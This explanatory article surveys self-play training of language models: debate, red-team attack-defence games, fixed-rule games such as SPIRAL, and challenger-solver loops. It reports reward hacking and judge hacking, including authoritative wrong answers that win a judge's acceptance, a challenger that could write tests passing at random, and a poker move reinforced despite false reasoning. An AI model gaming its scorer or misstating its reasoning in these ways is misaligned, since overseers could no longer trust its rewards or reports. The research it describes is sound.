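# Training AI by debate, red-team games and self-play without answer labels

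## How can a game produce a reward when nobody has the answers?

Self-play trains an AI model against itself, an earlier version of itself, or a second model that learns at the same time. The method developed in board games, where a program can play its own copy as often as the hardware allows and learn from the results. Researchers now also use it to train language models on tasks nobody has written answers for. Two players compete, something decides who won, and the outcome becomes the training signal.

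The contest can take several forms. Two copies of a model can play a game with fixed rules, one player can set problems for the other to solve, or an attacker can try to draw harmful output from a defender. In debate, proposed as a training method in 2018, one player gives an answer and another argues against it in front of a judge. None of these contests needs an answer key, but each needs something outside the players to decide who won, and the quality of that decision limits the quality of the training.

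### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a number, the reward, for what it did. A training algorithm then changes the program so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The rule the program uses to pick its next action is called the policy. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes how this applies to text, with the model as the policy, the text so far as the situation it faces, and the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action.

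A reward is easy to produce when a task has a ground-truth label, a correct answer known in advance that a program can check an output against. The program compares the last line of a solution with the stored answer, or runs code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Training on these rewards is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), and much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding depends on it.

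Most tasks can't be checked automatically, or can be checked only in part. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post from Google DeepMind's oversight team, argue that nearly every task has a "fuzzy" part. For example, tests can show that code runs, but not that another programmer could maintain it. Asking people to judge is slow, and becomes unworkable when a single attempt by an AI agent runs to millions of tokens. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, say that fields such as creative writing and the design of scientific experiments lag behind for this reason. Training in these fields relies on expert labels or on ratings from another model.

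Training on another model's ratings is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It is cheap and works on almost any task, but the rating model makes mistakes, which the policy being trained can learn to trigger. Reward hacking means earning more reward by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of doing the task better. The scorer here is whatever turns a finished attempt or game into rewards: fixed rules, a program, a judge model, a human, or agreement among samples. Some scorers use only the policy's own behaviour. *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026) lists several, including the model's confidence in its output and the consistency of its answers over repeated attempts.

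### What the rules do in backgammon, chess and Go

Tesauro argues in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that board games suit machine learning because they have a clear-cut measure of performance and a computer can easily simulate the board and the rules of legal play. His program learned backgammon by playing against itself, starting from random weights. *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* (Tesauro, 1994) reports that the program reached a strong intermediate level with only a raw description of the board as input. After he added hand-crafted features to the input, Tesauro estimated that it played extremely close to the level of the best humans.

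AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, dropped the hand-crafted features. A neural network takes a position and returns two things: a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate v of how the game will end. A tree search then tries out continuations, guided by those numbers, and returns an improved set of move probabilities, **π**. The program picks moves for both sides in this way until the game is over. The rules then supply the result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

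(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the network's forecast towards the actual result z, the second pulls its move probabilities towards what the search preferred, and the third keeps the parameters small. Apart from the rules that the search follows, z is the only quantity in the formula that comes from outside the network and its calculations. With no other outside information, AlphaZero started from random play and overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo in under two, though it used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games. In 100-game matches at tournament time controls, it lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo.

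Silver and colleagues used the same method for each game but trained a separate network for each one, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Later systems applied self-play to the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. *SPADE* (2026) traces this line of work from TD-Gammon to today's language models.

Self-play gave these programs an opponent that was always about as strong as they were, so the games stayed informative. The result of each game could not be wrong, because the rules define what counts as a win, such as checkmate in chess.

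When the game is a debate over a question, such as whether a certain drug lowers mortality, a second copy of the model can still serve as an opponent of the right strength. But unlike in chess, no rule ends the game and determines which copy was right, and the answer depends on facts outside the conversation. A game that rewards whoever convinces a judge trains the players to convince the judge. It favors true answers only to the extent that they are easier to defend than false ones. Consistent with this difficulty, *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) observes that most self-play with language models has stayed with code and mathematics, where automatic checks exist.

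### Four kinds of game

Many of these games are constant-sum: the players' rewards always add up to the same number, so one player gains only what the other loses. Chess with the scores above is zero-sum because the rewards add up to zero. In debate, they often add up to one. In the set-up of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), a judge model votes eight times on whether an answer is correct. If six votes accept it, the player who gave the answer, called the answerer, receives 0.75, and the critic who attacked it receives 0.25.

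| Game | Players | Scorer | What earns reward | Where outside information enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Two copies of one model | The rules of the game | Winning, for both | The rules, which people wrote |
| Problem-setting and problem-solving | Challenger and solver | A program, a reward model, or agreement among the solver's samples | Challenger: problems that are hard for the solver. Solver: answers the scorer accepts | Code execution, retrieved documents, or the human preferences behind the reward model; with agreement alone, almost nowhere |
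| Attack and defence | Attacker and defender | Usually a classifier or judge model that labels replies as harmful or safe | Attacker: drawing out a harmful reply. Defender: avoiding one, often while staying helpful | The definition of harm in the scorer's instructions and training data |
| Debate | Answerer and critic | A human or model judge | Answerer: the judge's acceptance. Critic: the judge's rejection | The judge's own knowledge, and any facts the judge can check |

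The last column varies most in the second row. In *Search Self-play* (2025), the challenger builds questions from documents retrieved by a search tool, and a separate step validates the answers against those documents, so the solver faces something close to a real label. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a reward model, a network that scores the quality of replies. The solver tries to maximise this score, and the challenger's reward is the negative of the solver's average score on its question. With one such reward model, the solver began answering most queries in Python, even when nobody had asked for code. The researchers then added a quality score, awarded by the original, untrained version of the players' model, to both players' rewards. This meant the game was no longer zero-sum, but the play stopped degenerating.

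### What a game settles into, if it settles

Theorists study the equilibria of these games. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Three versions of this idea matter for self-play.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies the others are using. In the textbook example, Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. It follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem that in a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same payoff in every Nash equilibrium, so the game has a single value.

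A Stackelberg equilibrium applies to games in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first. The follower sees that strategy and replies as well as possible, so the leader chooses it with that reply in mind. For example, when one child cuts a cake and the other picks a piece, the cutter's best strategy is to cut it evenly.

A dominant-strategy equilibrium is stricter than either, because each player's strategy must be at least as good as any alternative whatever the others do. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding what the item is worth to you is a dominant strategy. This kind of equilibrium would be the ideal guarantee for a truth-telling game, because a player could never do better by lying, even against an opponent who plays badly or strangely.

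Proofs about debate are statements about equilibria. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) count a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium of the game leads the answerer to be right on almost all questions. Their theorem concerns Stackelberg equilibria with the answerer as leader, and they present it as a result for training methods that converge to such equilibria. The theorem assumes this convergence and leaves open whether any practical training run would achieve it.

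The premise can fail in very simple games. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) analyses a large family of learning rules in which each player favours whatever would have scored best so far, with a penalty that keeps play from becoming too one-sided. In Matching Pennies, suppose the player who wants a match begins to show heads slightly too often. The opponent learns to show tails, the first player follows, the opponent moves back to heads, and the cycle repeats. The paper proves that in zero-sum games whose equilibrium mixes all the available actions, play returns arbitrarily close to almost every starting point, infinitely often. The average of play over time does approach the equilibrium, but this is of limited use to a developer, who normally deploys the model as it stands at one moment and not an average over its whole history.

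The proof assumes finite games and smooth, continuous learning, so it does not show that language models trained by self-play must cycle. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) finds the same recurrence in games with hidden information and proposes extra regularisation as a way to reach the equilibrium. A steady win rate can't show whether a particular training run is cycling, because both players may be changing at the same speed. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched saved versions of each debater against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Both players improved at first, the results levelled off after about 40% of the run, and no clear cycle appeared. The matched versions were at most 5% of the run apart, so the test would reveal a quick cycle more readily than a slow one.

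### The acceptance gap

Suppose training does converge. Whether it converges on correct answers still depends on the scorer, and a short calculation shows how. Take a scorer that accepts or rejects each answer and pays 1 or 0. It accepts a correct answer with probability a and an incorrect one with probability b. A policy that is right with probability p then earns, on average,

pa + (1 − p)b = b + p(a − b).

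The policy gets a reward of b no matter how bad its answers are. Accuracy adds p(a − b) to this, so the incentive to be right is a − b, the acceptance gap. The following numbers are invented.

| Scorer | a | b | Gap | Reward at 50% accuracy | Reward at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Harsh | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Indifferent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

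The lenient scorer accepts 40% of wrong answers, but a policy that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy still gains 0.15 in average reward. The harsh scorer rejects most correct answers but an even larger share of wrong ones, so improvement still raises the reward. The indifferent scorer gives the policy more reward than the harsh one does, but it accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, so improvement doesn't raise the reward.

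A scorer's accuracy is a poor guide to whether a policy can learn from it. Suppose a policy already answers 90% of questions correctly. A scorer that accepts every answer is right 90% of the time, but its gap is zero. The harsh scorer is right only 36% of the time on the same answers, and its gap is still 0.2.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what the gap does over a whole training run. They use its statistical name, Youden's index, and write it J. Their analysis covers GRPO, a widely used algorithm that draws a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each and divides by the standard deviation. If w is the share of wrong answers, η a learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then in their simplest model w changes at the rate

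dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)².

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of the gap J determines the direction of learning. Wrong answers die out if the gap is positive and take over if it is negative, while at zero the policy drifts. The size of a positive gap affects only how long learning takes, which explains the title. Dividing by σ also reduces how much a harsh scorer slows learning. At 50% accuracy, the harsh scorer in the table pushes the policy about half as hard as the lenient one, although its gap is only two fifths as large. A positive gap doesn't help at w = 1, because a policy that never produces a correct answer gives even a perfect scorer nothing correct to reward.

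Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python tasks while corrupting the pass-or-fail verdicts at chosen rates. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports consistent results from a similar sweep of error rates. With 5% errors of both kinds, the best score in training was 0.892. When the scorer rejected half of all correct solutions but accepted only 5% of wrong ones, the best score was 0.896. The lowest figure, 0.781, came when both error rates were 50%, making the gap zero. These runs used a single random seed, so the small differences mean little.

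In both experiments, the experimenters set the error rates and the policy could not alter them, which is not true of real scorers. With a judge model, b is an average over the wrong answers the policy produces, so the policy can change b by producing different ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 10% of plainly wrong ones and 95% of wrong ones written in an authoritative tone. If one wrong answer in twenty has that tone at the start, b is about 0.14 and the gap is 0.76. But an authoritative wrong answer earns 0.95 on average, more than the 0.90 for a correct one, so training makes such answers more common. As a result, b climbs towards 0.95 and the gap ends up slightly negative, even though the judge has not changed. Rad and colleagues note that both rates may drift as the policy and scorer develop, in which case their formula gives only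 the direction of learning at each moment.

An opponent can also change these rates. The hope in debate is that a critic who points out errors will lower b and barely change a. But a critic who can persuade the judge to reject correct answers lowers a as well, and if it wins every time, both rates and the gap between them fall to zero. This is judge hacking, a form of reward hacking that exploits a human or model judge. Kenton and colleagues think it will probably happen by default in debate training unless the rules restrict the players. A challenger, which chooses the questions, can exploit the scorer by favouring those on which the scorer is unreliable.

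Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. Their evidence comes from competition mathematics and one family of models, which is too narrow to support a claim about every fixed source of reward. Chess is also an exception. Its rules are a fixed source of reward, and AlphaZero used thousands of processors to optimise against them, but it had no flaws to exploit because winning under the rules was all that anyone wanted from it.

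## Does practice at games with fixed rules carry over to other reasoning?

In simple text games, as in chess, the rules determine every result. Developers have little use for a language model that only plays poker well. Researchers train models on these games in the hope that the practice will improve their reasoning elsewhere, mostly in mathematics, although the games contain no mathematics problems or answers.

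An early test used a word game called Adversarial Taboo. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to make a defender say it, while the defender tries to work out the word. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), a model first learned both roles by imitation, then played a copy of itself and trained on selected winning games. Its scores on several reasoning tests rose over three rounds of self-play and training. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) classes this method as offline because the model learned from stored games. Later systems keep updating the model as it plays, so its opponent improves too.

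### How SPIRAL turns a game into an update

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three small games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game. Kuhn poker has a three-card deck (jack, queen and king) and one round of betting. In the negotiation game, two players trade resources that they privately value differently.

A program picks a game and describes the opening position in text. The model writes its reasoning and then a move. The program extracts the move, updates the position and describes it to the same model, which now plays the other role. This continues until the game ends under its rules. The winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Players get no rewards before the end, so the final reward applies to every response a player wrote during the game. Training makes the winner's responses, including the reasoning, more likely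 and the loser's less likely.

The two roles are rarely equal, which complicates training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the player who moves first wins 70% of games and loses the rest, for an average reward of 0.4. The second player then averages −0.4. If the algorithm used these rewards directly, it would strengthen most of what the first player does, good or bad, and weaken most of what the second player does. These effects would cancel out over infinitely many games, but they add a lot of noise in a batch of 128. Subtracting one average for both roles wouldn't help, because that average is always zero in a zero-sum game.

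SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate baseline b for each role in each game. After a game with reward R, it updates the baseline and computes the advantage A, which replaces the raw reward in training:

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R, A = R − b.

In the example, a win is now worth 0.6 to the first player and 1.4 to the second, while a loss is worth −1.4 and −0.6. When Liu and colleagues removed the baselines, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until the model answered with little more than the word "bet". Its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

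### The reported gains

Liu and colleagues tested five models on six mathematics benchmarks and two broader ones, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects). For comparison, they also trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives the average percentage score over all eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
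|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation on every model, but the gains ranged from 1.4 to 10.5 points. Training on Kuhn poker alone brought the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4, close to its score after training on all three games.

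The choice of opponent also affected the results. Training against a player that moved at random led to collapse. Against a fixed model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but the reasoning gains were smaller than with self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that an opponent has to keep improving to force the model to reason. As evidence, they note that the self-play model won only 50–52% of its games against a version from 16 steps earlier, but two players that had stopped improving would also split their games evenly.

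Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) later reran SPIRAL's published code on Qwen3-4B-Base in *Stratagem* and found smaller gains. By their figures, the average score over the same eight tests rose from 33.1 to 37.5, less than half the original gain. On one competition set, AMC-23, the score fell from 50% to 45%, a difference of only two problems. Their scores appear to come from one attempt per problem, whereas Liu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts on the competition sets. Noise may therefore explain part of the gap between the two studies.

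### Do habits of reasoning carry over?

Liu and colleagues think the games teach habits that are also useful in mathematics. For example, a poker player who holds the jack, the lowest card, and faces a bet should fold, because folding loses the one chip already staked, while calling loses two since the jack can't win. Working this out takes case analysis (going through the options one by one) and an expected-value calculation (weighing each outcome by its probability). In one of their mathematics examples, the trained model solves an equation in two unknowns by setting one of them to 0, 1, 2 and so on, and checking each case.

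The researchers had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculation appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, perhaps because few of the problems call for it. The average mathematics score rose from 31.2 to 39.6 as these habits developed.

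This fits the explanation, but a model that improved at mathematics for some other reason might also set out its cases more clearly. A stronger test would be to suppress this habit during play and check whether the gain in mathematics disappears.

Feng and colleagues doubt that winning is enough to teach such habits, because a win also reinforces rules of thumb that are useless outside the game, such as "King beats Queen". In their system, GPT-4 grades how abstract the reasoning in each game is, and the grade scales the advantage from the game. A smaller bonus rewards reasoning that develops from turn to turn. The average over the eight tests rose to 43.3. Human annotators, who did not know which model had written what, rated the reasoning as more abstract than SPIRAL's, at 4.06 against 3.24 out of 5. However, using GPT-4 as a scorer alongside the rules makes judge hacking possible.

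### Would a coin toss have worked as well?

A more basic objection is that some models improve at mathematics under almost any reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little under random rewards or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition.

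The objection is especially relevant to self-play. A model playing a copy of itself wins about half the games that aren't drawn, and in Kuhn poker much depends on the deal. The model's reward might therefore carry little more information about good reasoning than a coin toss would.

Researchers disagree about why random rewards help. One explanation is clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the policy. Updates from random rewards should cancel out on average, but clipping can bias them towards what the model already does often, which for Qwen includes reasoning in the style of computer code. SPIRAL's settings also include such a limit.

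Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on random rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* also cites work that found gains outside the Qwen family and attributed them to the strength of the starting model, but it considers the question open.

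Format may matter as well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the layout of a prompt can considerably shift the starting scores of Qwen's mathematics models. In SPIRAL's tests against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained Qwen model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. The model probably often failed to give a legal move. Feng and colleagues' prompts for games and mathematics both ask the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so training on the games also gives it practice at the test's answer format.

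Some of SPIRAL's results count against the objection. Octothinker belongs to the Llama family, and its scores on six mathematics tests rose by 5.7 points on average. Training on these games did great harm in the run without role baselines, so not every update helps. Liu and colleagues also cite the collapse against random opponents as evidence that a noisy reward isn't enough. But a random opponent changes both the rewards and the positions the model sees, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

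*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows why everything except the factor being tested has to stay the same. When two versions of OLMo-2 were trained on the same responses and random rewards, one changed more than the other. In another experiment, which used strings of random tokens as prompts, adding a mathematics instruction sharply changed the results.

| Control | Expected if winning teaches reasoning | Expected if the starting model or the format explains the gain |
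|---|---|---|
| Same games, but a coin toss decides who gets +1 | Little or no gain | A similar gain |
| Reward for any legal move in the right format | A smaller gain than from winning | A similar gain |
| Same training on models that random rewards don't improve | The gain remains | Most of the gain disappears, unless format explains it |
| Mathematics problems written after the model's training data was collected | The gain remains | The gain shrinks if it came from memorised answers |

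SPIRAL provides some evidence on the third control, with a gain of 8.0 points for Octothinker but only 2.0 for Llama. Its AIME 2025 results are weak evidence on the last control. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 6.2% to 13.3%, but the Qwen3 models came out after that competition, so their training data may have included its problems. The coin-toss control would be the most informative, because it changes only the link between playing well and being rewarded.

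### More games, and a larger teacher

The strongest follow-up so far tests whether a wider range of games helps. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, had a language model write 26 new games based on SPIRAL's three. The larger Qwen3-32B played the games against itself, smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning and moves, and only then did the smaller models train by self-play. As a control, other copies imitated the same teacher on ordinary reasoning problems, with the same amount of text. These are the average scores on 13 tests:

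| Model | Before training | Imitation, ordinary problems | Imitation, games | Games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from imitating the larger model. Self-play adds between 0.3 and 2.8 points, with the two Qwen models gaining the most. These gains depend on a new kind of baseline, which pools results across related games because each game comes up only a few times. With SPIRAL's original baselines on the same games, self-play raised the Qwen models' scores by 0.2 and 1.7 points but lowered Mistral's by 0.6 and GLM's by 0.2.

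The choice of games made some difference. When Qwen3-4B-Base imitated the teacher on SPIRAL's three games alone, it scored 60.6, almost the same as with ordinary problems. This suggests that it mostly learned how the teacher reasons, regardless of the task. In mathematics, however, it scored 45.7 with the new games and 40.6 with ordinary problems, even though 43% of those problems were competition mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute the new games' advantage over SPIRAL's to arithmetic, which many of the new games require for scoring hands and trades. On Mistral, ordinary problems worked better by 5.8 points.

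Li and colleagues also tested the format explanation by keeping the boxed moves but removing the reasoning from the teacher's responses. Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell to 28.8, so boxing alone doesn't produce the gain. But this training also taught the model to answer without thinking, and it doesn't measure how much the model would gain from learning to reason at length and then box its answer.

### What the rules can't check

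Fixed rules score games reliably only if the code implements them correctly. In GameSmith, a second model wrote its own version of each new game from the same description, and a program compared the results. Li and colleagues then reversed the code that picks the winner in SPIRAL's three games. The rewards still added up to zero, the games ended normally, and every other automatic test passed. Only the comparison with the independent version revealed the error.

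Even with correct rules, only the model's moves are checked, not its written reasoning. Feng and colleagues describe a poker hand in which the untrained model held the jack, wrote that it had the king, and bet. If the opponent folded, the model would win the hand, and SPIRAL's training would then make the whole response more likely, including the false statement about the card.

The rules of a game don't reward the model for being right about anything outside the game. Researchers could measure the gains in mathematics only because the tests had answer keys.

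## How does a model learn from problems it sets itself?

Researchers can also train a model directly on mathematics or code by having one player, the challenger (some papers call it a proposer or a conjecturer), write problems for another, the solver. Often a single model plays both roles under different instructions. A copy of a chess program is always a well-matched opponent, but a model may write problems that are too easy or too hard for itself, so the challenger's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds.

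### One round of the loop

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained models on problems about short Python programs. Each problem has three parts: a program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. For example, a program might reverse a word and drop its vowels, so that "planet" becomes "tnlp". One round of training goes like this:

1. The challenger reads a few earlier problems and writes a new program and input, under instructions to make them different.
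2. A filter runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, load packages that could damage the system, or give different outputs on two runs. For the rest, it records the output.
3. The solver sees two of the three parts and makes several attempts at the missing one.
4. Python checks each attempt, and the solver earns 1 for a correct answer.
5. The challenger's reward depends on s, the share of attempts that were correct. It earns 1 − s, or nothing if the solver always or never succeeded.
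6. The training algorithm updates the model on its responses in both roles.

When the missing part is the input, several answers can be right ("plant" also becomes "tnlp"), so the check runs the program on the solver's input and compares the result with the given output. When the missing part is the program, the solver gets a short description and half of the input-output pairs. Its program must also work on the hidden half, so memorising the visible examples isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues keep a separate baseline for each role and type of problem, much as SPIRAL keeps one for each role in each game.

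The filter determines which self-generated problems the model may train on. It takes little compute but is imperfect, since a program that returns one output 90% of the time and another 10% of the time would still give matching outputs on two runs 82% of the time.

### Where the right answer comes from

Running a program in Python shows what it returns, but many problems can't be checked this way. The table compares four systems. As before, s is the share of attempts scored as correct, and m is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer.

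| System | Solver's reward | Challenger's reward | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 1 if running the program confirms the answer, otherwise 0 | 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1 | The Python interpreter |
| R-Zero | 1 if the answer matches the majority, otherwise 0 | 2m or 2(1 − m), whichever is smaller | Almost none during training |
| Language Self-Play | The score R for the reply | −V, where V is the average of R over the replies | The human preferences behind the reward model |
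| Search Self-play | 1 if the answer matches the one the question was built from, otherwise 0 | 1 − s | Answers from public datasets, and Wikipedia |

These are the basic formulas. Absolute Zero, for instance, also deducts points for wrong or badly formatted responses.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the answer key with a vote. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct, even if it is wrong. The reward for the challenger, which writes the questions, is usually written as 1 − 2|m − ½|, where m is the share of answers that match the most common one. This reward is highest when half of the answers match and zero when all of them do.

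The challenger and solver take turns training, and each stays frozen while the other trains (*Beyond Uncertainty*, 2026). *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, alternates five updates of the challenger with ten of the solver. The solver's reward drops sharply each time a new batch of questions arrives, because the challenger has learned to write harder ones.

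A vote measures disagreement, which isn't quite the same as difficulty. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to questions about images, objects that the reward measures only how confused the solver is, not whether a question would help it learn to use tools. *Beyond Uncertainty* adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree and a penalty for repetition.

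In Language Self-Play, R can come from an automatic check or a preference score, though the experiments used only preference scores from a reward model. The challenger can therefore increase its reward by generating questions that have no good reply. After 500 updates, it generated a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ, and after 1,000, a request for instructions for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank. Kuba and colleagues found that with an older reward model, rewards improved but scores on AlpacaEval, a separate test of instruction-following, did not. They acknowledge that the quality of the reward model limits what the method can achieve. *J-Zero* (2026) instead trains a judge along with the challenger and solver.

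In *Search Self-play*, the challenger takes an answer from a public training set and writes a question with that answer, though the paper describes the method as training without supervision. The method keeps a question only if the solver can answer it from the documents the challenger retrieved.

The challenger could still get flawed questions past this filter. After reading five biographies, it might write "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which is easy to answer from those five pages but impossible without them. The researchers therefore mixed in irrelevant documents. Without the filter, accuracy was 49.5% on ordinary questions and 36.7% on questions that combine several facts. The filter alone raised these figures to 58.5% and 38.2%, and adding four irrelevant documents raised them to 60.0% and 41.6%. Results were worse with seven irrelevant documents than with four, because the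 solver made mistakes when checking valid questions.

### Why problems of middling difficulty pay best

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at a problem and fails every time. Every attempt then matches the group's average, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The same happens if all eight succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is

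1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is 99% for p = 0.5 but only 8% for p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. Other algorithms have a similar limitation. A solver trained only on correct answers learns nothing from problems it never solves and little from problems it always solves.

The challenger must also estimate p from a few attempts, which changes the difficulty it should aim for. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) works out this change for a game played in real code repositories. The challenger plants a bug in working software and weakens the tests that would have caught it. The solver sees the original tests and has to repair the code so that it passes them.

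The challenger gets −1 if automatic checks find the bug invalid. For a valid bug, it gets −0.8 if the solver always or never succeeds, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed. The challenger will usually get −0.8 for a bug that the solver fixes once in a thousand attempts, even though 1 − 1.8s is almost 1 at that success rate, because the solver makes only eight attempts and all eight will nearly always fail.

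The number of successes k follows a binomial distribution, so the average reward for a valid bug is

R(p) = Σₖ C(8, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁸⁻ᵏ r(k/8),

where C(8, k) counts the ways to get k successes in eight attempts and r is the reward. The sum simplifies because r follows the straight line 1 − 1.8s almost everywhere. The average of s is p, so the average of the line is 1 − 1.8p. At s = 1, the line gives −0.8, which is exactly the penalty. At s = 0, it gives 1 instead of −0.8, so we have to subtract 1.8 times the probability of eight failures:

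R(p) = 1 − 1.8[p + (1 − p)⁸].

R is highest when 8(1 − p)⁷ = 1, which gives p = 1 − 8^(−1/7), or about 0.26. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2. The difference hardly matters, because R changes little between these two values.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds, p | Chance of a mixed group | Challenger's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | −0.68 |
| 0.05 | 34% | −0.28 |
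| 0.10 | 57% | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 83% | 0.34 |
| 0.26 | 91% | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 99% | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 83% | −0.44 |

Problems with p = 0.2 and p = 0.8 are equally likely to produce a mixed group, but this reward is much higher on average for the harder ones. Absolute Zero's formula has the same optimal p for the same number of attempts, because its average with eight attempts is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸. The optimal p falls to about 0.17 with 16 attempts and 0.06 with 64, because more attempts make it easier to tell a low success rate from zero.

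Rewarding the challenger for difficulty may matter less than the formulas imply. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the challenger only for passing the validity checks, the solver learned almost as well. They think a single number from eight attempts is too noisy for the challenger to learn what makes a bug hard. But the challenger still changed during that experiment because it shared its parameters with the solver.

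A fixed supply of problems works less well. When Wei and colleagues trained a solver only on bugs from earlier runs, it improved less than with self-play. In Search Self-play, freezing the challenger let the solver's training reward climb to about 0.9, but its scores on two test sets rose and then fell. The solver finished with an average of 44.2% over all seven test sets, compared with 49.5% when the challenger also learned.

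### What a capable challenger converges to

Wei and colleagues argue that in games where a challenger sets problems for a solver, a sufficiently capable challenger can earn its highest reward while the solver learns nothing useful. In chess, by contrast, more self-play should bring a player closer to perfect play.

If the challenger can write the tests, it could write one that ignores the code and passes at random 26% of the time. This is a dominant strategy because it keeps the solve rate at the challenger's optimum whatever the solver does. The test accepts correct and incorrect repairs equally often, so its acceptance gap is zero.

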